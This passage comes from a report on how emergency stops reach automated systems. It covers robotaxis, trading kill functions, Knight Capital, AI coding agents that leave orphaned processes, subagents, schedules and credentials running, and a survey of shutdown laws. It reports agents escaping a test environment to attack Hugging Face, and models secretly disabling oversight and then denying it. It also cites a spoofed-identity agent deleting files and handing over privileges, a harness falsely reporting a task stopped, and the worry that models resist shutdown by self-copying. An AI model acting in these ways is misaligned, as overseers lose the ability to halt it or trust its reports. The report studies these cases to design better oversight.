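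These cars stopped without being ordered to, because of a rule that a car without an answer should stay where it is. This resembles a passive stop, even where the radio link still works. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, but Waymo attributes the standstill to the backlog of requests. A system can therefore lose contact in practice because too few people are answering.

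Waymo instead told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to its post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published days later. If every car had frozen the moment service ended, the streets would have stayed blocked. The depots were not entirely dependable, because some of the company's facilities had lost power that afternoon.

The order in which cars move matters too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith notes that pictures of the jams show robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers requests one by one may release a car that is still blocked by another. Smith suggests that operators may have to treat the cars as one system and release certain cars first. He also argues that pausing in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as reaching a safe state. Waymo has since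 added an alarm for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests.

A second standstill followed in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Caixin Global (2026) reports that police began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service blocking the roads. A traffic officer quoted by Reuters (2026) put the number of stopped vehicles at 100 or more. Some had stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and Gioino (2026), writing in Fortune, says passengers were trapped for up to two hours. The doors could open, according to the Reuters story carried by GDN Online, but some passengers hesitated to step out into heavy traffic.

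Police reported no injuries and blamed a "system failure", but the cause was still under investigation. EVMagz reports that Apollo Go's customer service mentioned network abnormalities to local media. Neither statement establishes that the cars stopped because they were programmed to do so when they lost signal. By late April, China had suspended new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding driverless cars to their fleets, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026).

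### An order to leave

California has since added a zone command for driverless cars to its rules, to clear them from an area. A local emergency official can send companies an electronic message that marks out the area, such as the streets around a burning building. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, an announcement by the state's motor vehicle department, says that companies must direct their fleets to leave the area within two minutes of receiving the message. Cars already inside must drive out, as Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* explains, and others must stay away. The official sets how long the order lasts and can extend it, according to the California DMV's statement of reasons. The emergency provisions apply from 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's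 *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

The two minutes appear to be the time a company has to send its direction. The cars may need longer to get out, and a car that has lost its connection will not receive the direction. The order would also have been little help to a robotaxi in San Francisco that was boxed in by others. Still, a stationary car in front of a fire engine is itself a hazard, and the order addresses this where a plain halt does not.

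The state can also impose limits that take effect more slowly and last longer. The California DMV may restrict the size of a company's fleet, or where, how fast and in what weather its cars drive. For example, it can take cars off the streets of one district, or off all streets in heavy rain, without shutting down the whole service.

### Kill functions in automated trading

A trading firm's fleet consists of programs, which can have thousands of orders waiting at several exchanges. A faulty program can lose a lot of money before anyone understands the fault. The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm, therefore requires a *kill functionality* in Article 12. The firm must be able to cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to.

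The words "any or all" require a firm to be capable of both a wide stop and a narrow one. A firm would not comply if it could only cancel everything, or if it had to log in to each exchange separately to cancel its orders. To make the narrow stop possible, the article also requires the firm to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, trading desk or client responsible for each order. If one client's program goes wrong, the firm can then withdraw that client's orders and leave the others in place.

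The firm has to record each order's origin when it sends the order, because it is too late to work that out once someone needs the kill function. This is like knowing which truck is in which aisle of the warehouse, except that an order's origin never changes.

Trading firms can also lose contact with an exchange. Many exchanges offer a setting called *cancel on disconnect*, which withdraws a firm's waiting orders when its connection drops. Like the other loss-of-signal rules, this one can do damage. For example, a firm may have bought shares and placed an order to limit its losses on them. If the connection drops and the exchange cancels that order, the firm still owns the shares but has lost its protection.

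A kill function also cannot undo trades a firm has already made by mistake. It only cancels orders that nobody has accepted yet. A program can still send new orders after that, so someone has to halt the program as well.

### Knight Capital and the eighth server

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital could not stop its own program quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order against the company.

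Knight used an automated router to carry out its customers' orders. The router split a large *parent order*, such as an instruction to buy 10,000 shares, into smaller *child orders*, which it sent to exchanges and other venues. It had to count the shares it had obtained so that it would stop sending child orders once it had filled the parent order.

The router's software still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 the company moved the counting step elsewhere in the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

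In July 2012 Knight installed new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors. The code reused a flag (a marker in an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. The router ran on eight servers, but a technician copied the code to only seven. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

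When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the same flag activated Power Peg. In about 45 minutes the router processed 212 parent orders and obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales, and lost more than $460 million.

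Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Once the losses began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This left the old code on all eight, so further flagged orders also activated Power Peg on the seven servers that had been working correctly.

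People can't safely choose a narrow stop unless they know where the danger comes from. The team reasonably assumed that the newest change was to blame and applied the fix to the wrong servers. Switching off the eighth server would have been the narrowest effective stop, but they didn't know it was the faulty one. Switching off the entire router would have interrupted legitimate business, but it required no diagnosis.

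The kill function that Article 12 of the EU regulation later required could have cancelled the child orders still waiting at exchanges, but Knight's losses came from millions of orders that other traders had already accepted. Knight needed to stop the router from sending more.

### Levels, lost contact and bad places

Although these systems differ, their designers must all decide in advance which levels of stop exist, what a unit does when it loses contact, and what happens to a unit that has halted in a bad place.

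| System | Levels of stop or restriction | When contact fails | After a halt in a bad place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse trucks | Truck, zone, fleet | Stop at once, or drive to a bay | Staff move or restart the truck |
| Underground trains | One train, a section of line, one direction | Emergency brake if the track code is missing | Driver investigates, then opens some doors or moves the train |
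| Robotaxis | Car, marked area, fleet | In San Francisco, wait for an assistant | Car pulls over, or a crew retrieves it |
| Automated trading | Trader, desk, client, venue, firm | Exchange may cancel waiting orders | Firm sells or buys back unwanted positions |

Plans seem to fall short most often on the third matter, at least in these cases. The Underground had one rule for stopping in a good place and another for opening doors safely, but a train half in and half out of the station met the first rule and made the second slow to carry out. Waymo could recall its fleet, but it gave the general order nearly an hour after the queue of requests began to grow. A few well-documented failures can't show how often such plans work, because people rarely investigate a stop that goes smoothly.

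Every level above the single unit also depends on an accurate list of what it covers. The warehouse computer needs a record of which trucks are in aisle 7, and a trading firm has to know whose orders it is cancelling. Knight's staff knew that they had eight servers, but not that one was running different code from the other seven.

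## What an AI agent leaves running when it is stopped

Unlike Knight Capital's staff, who had eight servers to check, the programmer in the checkout case has no list of what to check. In half an hour the agent has sent requests, launched programs, handed work to subagents, saved notes and used several accounts. Pressing Stop affects only the parts of this work that the harness tracks and that its developer chose to halt.

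People also stop agents routinely. In the logs of one user of Crewroom, Joshi's own harness, Joshi counted 40 turns that the user stopped and 320 that ran to completion. A *turn* is everything between the message that starts some work and the moment the harness returns control. The logs are incomplete and cover only one user, but someone who stops one turn for every eight that finish will often interrupt the agent in the middle of something.

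### Work in the middle of an exchange

When the programmer presses Stop, the harness may already have sent a request to the model. It cannot take the request back, and the programmer may have to pay for the reply. But the reply has no effect if the harness discards it.

Some harnesses start running tool calls before the model's reply is complete. According to Joshi, they commonly run read-only calls, such as opening a file, as soon as the call arrives, which saves seconds each time. If the harness then discards the reply, a command it started early can keep running under an identifier the model never received. The model cannot later request that it be stopped, because nothing in the conversation shows that it started.

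A stop may also come while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request. Joshi warns that a harness can treat the stop as another failure. It usually responds to a failure by resending the request or switching to another model, so the stop could cause the request it should have prevented.

A *tool call in flight* is one that has started but not yet returned a result. If the tool is a command on the programmer's laptop, the harness has to end a process. If it is a request to another company's service, such as one to create a test customer in a payment system, the harness can only stop waiting, because the service already has the request and will probably complete it. If the harness then records the call as cancelled, the model may create the customer a second time. When a crash interrupts a call, Joshi recommends telling the model that the outcome is unknown and that it should check before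 repeating the call, and the same message would suit a stop.

Messages that the programmer typed while the agent was busy can also survive a stop. Restarting the harness erases a queue kept in memory, but some harnesses store the queue with the conversation. Joshi describes a design with three queues, two kept by different parts of the harness and a third for messages from other agents, so clearing one leaves the other two. In Claude Code, as the first section explained, pressing Esc sends the waiting messages at once.

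Finally, the agent may be waiting for permission to do something, such as delete an old test database. If the stop leaves that request on the screen, a late click on "Allow" can still delete the database. This is an easy mistake when the request also appears on a phone. The harness should therefore withdraw the request without reporting it to the model as a refusal, because the model may then avoid a step that nobody objected to.

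### Parents, children and orphans

Programs on the laptop survive because stopping a program does not always stop the other programs it started. A running program is called a *process*, and each process has a number. Suppose the harness is process 100. To launch the trial shop, it starts a command shell as process 200, and the shell starts the web server as process 201. The harness saves the number 200 as its record of the task. When it later ends process 200, the shell closes, but the web server keeps serving pages.

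The operating system records that 200 started 201, but it does not end a child when the parent ends. On Linux and similar systems, process 201 becomes an *orphan*, and the system normally assigns it a new parent, process 1, called *init*. The harness has now lost track of the server, because the number it saved belongs to a process that no longer exists. In other circumstances this behaviour is useful, because an administrator can start a web server from a short script and the server keeps running after the script finishes.

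To stop both processes, the harness can send the signal to their *process group*. A child normally belongs to its parent's group, but programs designed to run in the background often leave that group.

A forced stop in Hitachi's job scheduler, a program that runs other programs on a schedule, can reach fewer processes on Windows than on UNIX. On UNIX, it sends the whole process group a signal that no program can ignore. On Windows, the scheduler calls a function that ends one process, and a child process started from a user's program "cannot be killed," according to the manual page *Killing jobs*. Windows allows a program to group processes and end them together, so the limit comes from the function that the scheduler uses.

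Hitachi provides a gentler method for scripts written in its own scripting language. The scheduler sends the script a request to end, which also ends the programs the script started directly, but any program those started in turn keeps running. If the script has not ended within 30 seconds, the scheduler falls back on the Windows function, which is more forceful but ends only the script, so everything the script started keeps running.

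The same rule can apply to agents themselves. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which every agent is an ordinary process and a subagent is its child, which may run in the background. Ending the parent would not by itself end the subagent. An agent can also replace itself with a fresh instance when its conversation grows too long for the model. The fresh instance runs as the same process, so a stop sent to that process number would still reach it, but subagents started before the replacement would need separate stops.

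### How three coding agents stop a task

Orphans also occur in widely used products. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that coding agents now do much of the work of an operating system, such as starting processes and saving state, without most of its protections. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI inside containers (isolated software environments). They judged each result by examining the container rather than relying on the agent's report.

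One experiment tested whether each agent could stop a background task by its identifier. Claude Code reported success and deleted the task from its list, but the process kept running with init as its new parent. The identifier belonged to a wrapper around the program, like process 200 in the example above. Codex CLI stopped the task by sending Ctrl-C to its terminal session. Gemini CLI could list its background processes but had no tool to stop them, and its identifiers also belonged to wrapper shells.

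Li and colleagues ran this experiment five times for each product and got the same result each time. They point out that five out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57 per cent, so they claim only that they saw no exceptions. They tested particular versions of the products and notified the makers, who may have changed the products since. The experiment tested the tools that an agent calls to stop its own tasks, so it does not show what happens when a person presses a key.

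The Claude Code result is worse than an ordinary leftover process. The patch in the first section left development servers running on purpose and provided a separate command to end them. But in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the agent asked for the task to end and received confirmation, so it had no reason to check. The task also no longer appeared on the list where a person might have noticed it was still running.

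### Joshi's tests of a stop

Joshi's paper sets out the design decisions in a harness as a series of cards, each with conditions to test. The card on stopping has five conditions:

| Condition after a stop | Evidence in Crewroom |
|---|---|
| No tool starts, and the harness sends the model no new request | Tested |
| The harness withdraws every open approval request from that turn | Tested |
| The conversation's subagents stop and report who stopped them | Tested |
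| The harness later tells the model only what is true | Open |
| The program runs its closing routines and exits with the correct code | Open |

"Tested" means a test of the condition passed when Joshi recorded the evidence. "Open" means the matter is unresolved, or the condition proved false in Crewroom and still needs a fix. A third label, "Believed", marks conditions that rest on reasoning or partial evidence, but none of these five has it.

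The last two conditions are open because, in the first section's trial, Crewroom reported a 30-second command as aborted while it was still running. In all three runs, the command still made its intended change. The harness waited for it and then exited with code 0, which conventionally means success.

None of the five conditions requires a running command to end, and the first only forbids new ones. Joshi lets the designer choose between killing the command's process group, which loses partial work, and letting background work continue as long as the model knows about it. The test that accompanies the card is stricter because it also checks for child processes that are still alive. By the wording of the conditions alone, though, Crewroom's main fault was the false report.

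Joshi found related faults elsewhere in Crewroom. In one run, the harness reported that a command with a three-second limit had timed out, but the command finished its work and held up the turn for 45 seconds. In 15 of 88 runs, processes that tools had started were still alive one second after the harness exited. Joshi did not measure how long they lasted, so some may have been closing normally. When Joshi killed the harness outright instead of pressing Ctrl-C, the 30-second command ended with it in all three runs. With Hitachi's scheduler on Windows, the harsher stop reaches less, so users cannot reliably judge how far a stop reaches by how forceful it is.

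Joshi, the only author, built the harness, wrote the checklist and scored it without a second rater. Joshi ran the tests in a mode that takes a single instruction and exits, with scripted replies in place of a real model. The harness is private and the test programs are unpublished, so nobody else can repeat the work. The failures are more convincing than the passes, because a developer has little reason to invent faults in their own product. One of the stop tests also failed once in ten grouped runs, and Joshi found no cause. A short series of tests can easily miss a fault that appears only when two events happen almost together.

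### Subagents and the tasks that wait for them

Whether a subagent keeps running after its parent is stopped depends largely on what the two share. In *Sema Code* (2026), a design for coding agents, subagents share only an *abort controller* with the main agent, not its conversation or tool results. The abort controller is a common stop signal that can halt the main agent and all its subagents. This describes how the system should work and does not test whether every subagent stops.

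Even when a subagent does stop, its stopping may allow other work to start. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) describes a system in which a coordinating model divides a job into subtasks, some of which wait for others to finish. If the coordinator cancels a running subtask, the system kills its process and records the cancellation in place of a result. The system counts a cancelled subtask as finished, so the subtasks that were waiting for it then go ahead.

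In the checkout case, suppose a third subagent is waiting to write the repair once the first has found the fault. If the programmer cancels only the first subagent's search, the third may start writing a repair for a fault that hasn't been found. A check of running processes at the time of the stop would not have shown the third subagent, because it wasn't running yet.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* also describes a stricter form of cancellation, which removes the subtask from the plan. In the same step, the coordinator must decide what each dependent subtask should do instead, and the system rejects the change if any of them still refers to the removed subtask. This takes more effort, but it prevents dependent subtasks from going ahead merely because the coordinator overlooked them.

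### Schedules, credentials and saved notes

Some leftovers, such as the nightly job, need no running process. Li and colleagues found that a scheduled task in Claude Code still existed when they resumed a session, though it did not start in the headless (no-screen) mode they were using. They list scheduling as a standard feature of Claude Code, and as partial or optional in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

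A credential also stays valid after the agent stops. The service that issued it will accept it from any program until it expires or someone revokes it. Programmers often keep keys in *environment variables*, which are settings that a process normally copies from its parent, so the web server that the agent launched may hold the same keys as the agent. Li and colleagues found that, under all three products, one process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, so an orphan may also be able to obtain keys that it was never given.

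Subagents can have the same access as their parents. Li and colleagues tested whether a subagent could write files outside the agent's working folder, in three permission modes for each product. In all 45 runs, the subagent could do so exactly when its parent could. A subagent that survives a stop may therefore still be able to do what the programmer was trying to prevent.

Saved notes can carry a mistake into later sessions. Suppose the agent was changing the wrong version of the code because it had written in its memory file that the checkout page is in the folder "shop-old". Stopping the agent doesn't change the note. Li and colleagues found that text in such a file reappeared in the model's input at the next session in all three products, and that a note in the user's general file appeared in every project. A new agent working on the shipping page would also read the note about "shop-old".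 Deleting the file didn't fully erase the note, because the record of the earlier session contained a copy.

### Several places to halt one agent

Perez argues that someone can interrupt an agent at several points, and that a halt at one may leave activity running at another. A *hard stop* revokes the system's identity and authorisations, while a *soft stop* removes some of its permissions or tools. The hardware that runs the model can also enforce a halt. Even the program around the model usually has several parts, including one that drives the model, connectors that link it to tools, and the outside services.

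The checkout case shows how much the choice of site matters. The table assumes the nightly job runs in the cloud and uses the programmer's own model account.

| Where the halt applies | What it prevents | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The account's access to the model | New decisions by the agent, its subagents and the nightly job | The trial shop and any command already running |
| The harness on the laptop | New steps by the agent and the subagents inside the harness | The nightly job, and the trial shop if it becomes an orphan |
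| The credential for the team's code | Changes to the team's code | The agent's planning, its edits on the laptop and the trial shop |
| The laptop's power | Everything on the laptop | The nightly job and requests that other services have already received |

Cutting off the model prevents any agent from deciding on a new step, but the other sites are still needed because a program that is already running doesn't need the model. Once an agent has started a loop that deletes a thousand files, the loop will delete all of them without another decision. Cutting off the whole account also halts the programmer's other agents, including any that are working properly.

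Perez adds that even at one site, the permissions needed for a lasting halt may belong to different parties. The programmer can close the harness, but perhaps only a colleague can revoke the team's credential, and only the cloud company's system can delete the nightly job. The programmer may only be able to request those last two steps.

An intrusion in July 2026 shows the problem when two companies are involved. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, and about 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its computers, but it could not halt them at their source without knowing who was running them.

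### What a stop cannot take back

Lu explains that a shutdown can stop only activity still under the operator's control. It does not necessarily undo actions the agent has already completed, such as changing another organisation's system or sending information out.

In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, an agent sells a person's investments faster than the person can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow, costly and incomplete. Knight Capital was in a similar position after other traders had accepted its orders. In another, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, and capacity returns only over several days.

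An outside effect can also start new work. If the agent has emailed a supplier's agent to ask for a change to the payment page, that agent may begin the job after the programmer presses Stop. Perez lists such instructions, along with scheduled tasks, among the things a clean stop has to close one by one. The supplier's agent runs on someone else's computers, so the programmer has to ask the supplier to stop it. If the agent has also sent test receipts to real customers, the programmer can only write to them and explain.

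## How far a halt of an AI agent should reach

A stop cannot undo what an agent has already done, so its value depends on how much further action it prevents, and therefore on how much it halts. In the checkout case, the candidates for halting include the agent, its subagents and the nightly job, along with things the agent never started, such as other programs that use the same password.

Suppose the programmer's company also runs a nightly sales report and a payroll agent. The checkout agent scheduled the report during an earlier task, and the report has run correctly since. Another department started the payroll agent, which pays the staff each month and logs in to the company's database with the same credential as the checkout agent.

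### From one turn to every copy

The narrowest stop ends the current turn and leaves the session open. This suits a programmer who wants to correct the agent and carry on, and it destroys the least work. Anthropic chose it for the Esc key in Claude Code. But background subagents keep working, possibly continuing the mistake the programmer noticed.

A slightly wider stop ends the agent itself, so it can't begin another turn. Its subagents keep running, which is useful if one is halfway through a sound set of tests, but the agent that was going to check and combine their results is gone. This can also happen by accident, when a stop orphans the subagents.

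A stop can also cover the *task tree*, which is the agent and everything it started, directly or through others. Lu recommends this for AI evaluations, where testers let an agent work in a closed environment to see what it does. Lu's "coordinated shutdown" cancels running and pending tasks, switches off schedules and revokes the permissions that the work used. It also disables saved instructions that could restart the work, and it may extend to other programs that have already acted on those instructions. A mistaken order spreads down the tree, so a stop that covers the tree can follow it. In the company's case, though, the tree includes the sales report, which nobody has a reason to stop. Losing work is usually less harmful in a test environment than in a company.

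Revoking a credential affects every program that uses it, no matter who started the program, including a thief's programs and others that appear in no record. The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, similarly provides for suspending a single account or user. But revoking a credential also stops unrelated work. The payroll agent loses access to its database, while the trial shop stays up because it can run without the credential.

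A *deployment* is one organisation's use of an AI system, including all the agents and users involved. The organisation can suspend it without diagnosing the fault, and usually without asking anyone else. The EU AI Act places the duty to suspend use on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, which it calls *deployers*. However, everyone in the organisation loses the service at once, and other organisations may keep running the same faulty system.

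The widest stop covers every copy of the model, and only this stop fully deals with a fault in the model itself. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Stopping every copy is also the most disruptive option, because it cuts off people whose agents are working well, as happened when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

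These scopes are not always nested. The payroll agent is outside the checkout agent's task tree but shares its credential, while the trial shop is in the tree but doesn't need the credential. A stop that reaches more programs can therefore miss one that a smaller stop would halt.

### Matching the scope to the cause

The cause of the trouble is the best guide to scope, because it shows where else the same trouble is likely to appear.

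If the programmer gave the agent the wrong folder, the agent passed that mistake on to its subagents and the nightly job. The halt should cover every task in the tree that descends from the bad instruction. There is no reason to stop the sales report, which came from an earlier instruction, or a colleague's copy of the agent, which has a different instruction.

If someone has stolen the credential, revoking it shuts out everyone who uses it, including the thief. Halting the task tree, or even every agent the company owns, would leave the thief logged in, because the thief's program isn't one of them. After revoking the credential, the company can issue a new one to the programs it recognises, including the payroll agent.

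A fault in the model calls for a wider stop. If the model misreads dates in the American order, taking 4 July for 7 April, every copy will make the same mistake, and stopping one task tree won't prevent the others from making it. But if the fault only does damage when agents schedule payments, the provider may be able to switch off that use and leave the rest running.

Some causes match none of the six scopes. A false note in a shared memory file affects every agent that reads the file. A bug in one version of a harness affects everyone who installed that version, whichever model they use. The method is still to work out what shares the cause and stop all of it.

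A single incident can also have two causes with different scopes. Perez describes an agent that took orders from a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent deleted its files, gave the stranger its administrative privileges and shut itself down. Halting the task tree would limit the damage from those orders. But the agent had failed to check who was giving them, and another stranger could exploit the same weakness in any agent with the same setup.

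### When nobody knows the cause

People usually press Stop before they know what caused the problem. A programmer, for example, may see only that an agent is changing the wrong files. The cause could be a bad instruction, a stolen credential or a fault in the model, and how far the halt should reach depends on which it is.

Automatic monitoring helps more with deciding when to stop an agent than with deciding how far the stop should reach. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026) by Dhodapkar and Pishori, which is about agents that commit violations through small steps that each look reasonable. Their monitor detected 94.7 per cent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead. That may be enough warning to halt the agent, but it does not show whether other agents are about to commit the same violation.

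The company can carry out the stop in two stages, first pausing everything that a likely cause could affect, then releasing each part once evidence shows that it is safe to do so. This resembles the machinery default, where the stop covers the whole machine unless the designer can justify less. It works well when a pause does little harm and is easy to reverse. Pausing the payroll agent for an hour in the middle of the month would disrupt almost nothing, but on the morning of payday it could leave hundreds of people without their wages.

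The alternative is to stop one part and widen the stop if the trouble continues. This makes sense when halting is expensive and the harm builds up slowly. It would have been a poor choice for Knight Capital, which was losing about ten million dollars a minute while its staff looked for the fault.

### A rule for each part

A simple rule can combine these considerations. It is an illustration, and in practice people would have to guess the numbers. Halt part *i* when

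*pᵢ* × *hᵢ* > *cᵢ*

where *p* is the chance that the part will do harm if it keeps running, *h* is the size of that harm and *c* is the cost of halting the part. Both *h* and *c* must be in the same unit, for example dollars.

| Part | *p* | *h* | *p* × *h* | *c* | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent | 0.3 | 1,000 | 300 | 20 | Yes |
| Nightly sales report | 0.01 | 500 | 5 | 40 | No |
| Payroll agent | 0.05 | 2,000 | 100 | 300 | No |

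Under the rule, the company halts only the subagent. This has an expected cost of 125 dollars, with 20 for the halt and 105 for the risk from the two parts still running. Halting all three parts would cost 360 dollars, and halting none would have an expected cost of 405 dollars.

The figure of 0.05 for the payroll agent can come from uncertainty about the cause. Suppose the programmer puts the chance of a bad instruction at 75 per cent, a fault in the model at 15 per cent and a stolen credential at 10 per cent. The company's records show that the payroll agent took no work from the checkout agent, so a bad instruction could not have reached it. If the model is at fault, the payroll agent has a 10 per cent chance of doing harm. If someone has stolen the credential, the chance is 35 per cent. Together this gives

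0.75 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.35 = 0.05

Now suppose the records are poor. The programmer can no longer rule out that the checkout agent passed something to the payroll agent, and estimates that a bad instruction would lead the payroll agent to do harm 20 per cent of the time. This adds 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 to *p*, raising it to 0.2. The expected harm is now 400 dollars, more than the 300 it costs to halt the payroll agent, so halting it is now the better choice.

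The payroll agent itself has not changed. The company delays the wages because it cannot show that they are safe, although they would have been safe four times out of five. Lu likewise argues, without giving numbers, that incomplete records make it harder to stop only the affected work, so a shutdown may interrupt unrelated tasks.

The rule's main weakness is that it treats each part separately. If the payroll agent uses the sales report to work out commissions, halting the report also disrupts wages, so the cost is more than 40. The probabilities are connected too. If the sales report suddenly contains wrong dates, a fault in the model becomes more likely, so the programmer should raise *p* for the payroll agent as well.

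The rule also treats the harm from halting as fixed, but it can change by the hour, and the company can often reduce it. For example, the company might let the payroll agent calculate wages but not send them. If a service has to keep running, Lu advises putting a trusted replacement in place before stopping the agent.

The rule is of little use for rare disasters because nobody knows *p* well enough. If the harm would be ten billion dollars, the expected harm is 10,000 dollars at a chance of one in a million and 10 dollars at one in a billion, and few people could say which chance is right. An estimate of *p* may also be far too low if it relies on the agent's own account. Perez cites experiments in which models secretly disabled their oversight mechanisms and then denied it.

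### What the law aims to stop

Legislators have mostly written about systems, services and models. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act does not define a safe state or explain how a system reaches one.

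This gap matters for actions an agent has already scheduled. Suppose a company uses a high-risk agent to screen job applicants, and the agent has scheduled two hundred rejection letters for midnight. Someone presses Stop at 6 p.m. If the letters still go out, one lawyer could argue that the system never halted, and another that it halted at 6 p.m. and the mail server sent the letters.

Under Article 26(5), a deployer that has reason to think a high-risk system may present a risk even when people follow the instructions must suspend its use of the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. The suspension applies only to that deployer, so another company with the same system has no such duty until it has its own reason for concern.

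Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission ask providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind most agents, to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The article comes closest to a stop for every copy, but taking a model off the market does not necessarily end a task that an agent has already begun.

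SB 1047 used the broadest term, *full shutdown*, which meant ending a model's training, its operation and the operation of all derivatives under the developer's control. A derivative is a version that someone makes from the model, for instance by training it further. The developer's own retrained versions would have had to stop, but a version that another company had downloaded and retrained on its own computers would not. The bill also required developers to set out in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, and to consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure (*c* in the rule above). California's governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

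Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an emergency shutdown that covers both the operation of the technology and the provision of services to others. The head of any central government agency can request it to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. Requests can go to developers, providers or users, so the scope depends on the recipient. A user may be able to stop only one deployment, while a provider may be able to stop thousands. A newer Korean law on AI, in force since January 2026, provides for research into how to implement the shutdown, which suggests that this is still unsettled.

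Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence requires developers and providers to respond to a serious incident with technical measures to fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system. State agencies can also require a suspension or recall when necessary. Perez thinks this article assigns responsibility for stopping more completely than the other national laws he examined. But it applies to the AI system and doesn't distinguish between an agent and the work it has started elsewhere.

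The AI Kill Switch Act has the most varied list of stops. Companies would have to be able to stop *inference* (running a model to produce output), cut off users' access, suspend access for one account, user or "use pattern", and shut the technology down. The bill applies to AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Suspending a use pattern could deal with the date fault described earlier by blocking payment scheduling across many accounts while leaving other uses alone.

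*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop only after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment from a monitoring mechanism, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Incidents during structured testing do not count. That exception is awkward because the bill followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the exception might no longer apply once agents escape that environment. But the bill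 does not define "other structured testing", and a company could argue that the test was still under way.

Semafor also raises the objection that a capable model might resist, for example by copying itself across the internet or disabling the switch. The bill treats sabotage and concealment as grounds for an order, but the order goes to the company, which may have no control over a copy on someone else's computers.

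| Legal text | What has to stop | Who can trigger it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | A high-risk AI system | The person overseeing it | Adopted 2024, applies in stages |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | One deployer's use of a high-risk system | The deployer | Adopted 2024, applies in stages |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | A general-purpose model's availability on the market | European Commission | Adopted 2024, applies in stages |
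| California SB 1047 | Training, the model and derivatives the developer controls | The developer | Vetoed September 2024 |
| South Korea, Article 60 | The technology's operation and services to others | Head of any central agency | In force |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | An AI system | Developer, provider or state agency | In force since March 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Inference, user access, an account or use pattern, or the whole technology | Secretary of Homeland Security | Introduced July 2026, in subcommittee |

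None of these provisions, as Perez sets them out, refers to an agent's subagents or scheduled jobs. A person who has given a bad instruction needs to stop the whole task tree, and whether they can depends on what the harness maker built.

### Seven binding requirements in forty instruments

Perez looked for stop requirements in forty instruments, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own safety frameworks. He counted a requirement if it gave a public authority the power to order a halt, obliged a private party to carry one out, or required the system to include the capacity to halt.

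Seven instruments have a binding requirement of this kind: the EU AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, Vietnam's law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law and the older Korean law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others act on a service or its use. Under the California law, for example, a provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has removed the system's ability to label AI-generated content. Other customers can keep using the system.

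The ratio of seven to forty depends partly on how Perez counted. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which deal with much the same problem. Counting them as one entry would reduce the total to 28. Another nine are technical standards or corporate frameworks, which rarely bind anyone. Perez also left out laws that regulate an existing activity, such as driving, so his count excludes a regulator's power to take robotaxis off the road. He does not claim to have covered every country, and several of the enacted instruments are not yet in force.

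The main gap he found is that no instrument in the survey provides for halting an agent at several places at once or sets out the order in which to do it. A different ratio would not remove this gap.

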